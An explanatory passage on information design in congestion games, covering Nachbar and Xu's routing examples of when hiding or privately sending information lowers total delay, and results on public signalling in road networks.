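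Hiding information can achieve the full factor $r$. In one of Nachbar and Xu's routing examples, half a unit of traffic starts in the north of a city and half a unit in the south. The northern road to the centre has a delay equal to the traffic on it, and the southern road always has a delay of 1. Two roads lead from south to north, one with no delay and the other with a delay of 2, and each is equally likely to be the fast one.

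If drivers know which route is fast, all the southern drivers cross to the north, and the total delay is 1. If they don't know, crossing adds an expected delay of 1, so they stay in the south, and the total is ½ · ½ + ½ · 1 = 3/4. Knowing therefore increases the total delay by a factor of 4/3, which equals the price of anarchy in both states.

In another of their examples, only private messages reduce the total delay. One road always has a delay of 1. Of two other roads, one has a delay equal to its traffic and the other has a delay of 2, and each is again equally likely to be the good one. Every public scheme leads to a total delay of 1. If the sender instead tells a random half of the drivers which road is good, those drivers take it, the others stay on the first road, and the total delay falls to 3/4.

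Equilibria with known types can limit how much players gain from secrecy, but they do not limit how much players lose when they are told nothing. Nachbar and Xu give the example of a single player who must find the one winning option among n. With full information she always wins, and without it she wins with probability 1/n, although the price of anarchy is 1 in every state. In the depot example, which has several players, revealing all destinations reduces the cost from 9.1 to 1, even though every equilibrium with known destinations is optimal.

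In road networks, fully informing drivers is often best. *Public Signals in Network Congestion Games* (2022) proves that no public signaling scheme beats full information if all drivers share an origin and a destination, each road has an affine delay with an uncertain constant part, and the network is series-parallel. A series-parallel network consists of smaller ones joined end to end or side by side. On other networks, full information can be worse than a vaguer message.

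*Information Design for Congestion Games with Unknown Demand* (2023) instead considers uncertainty about the amount of traffic. It compares public signalling schemes on several networks, with 40 test cases for each. Full information was the best scheme in most cases and only marginally worse than the best in the rest. The best scheme was slightly but consistently better than no signal, but still notably worse than the optimal traffic pattern.
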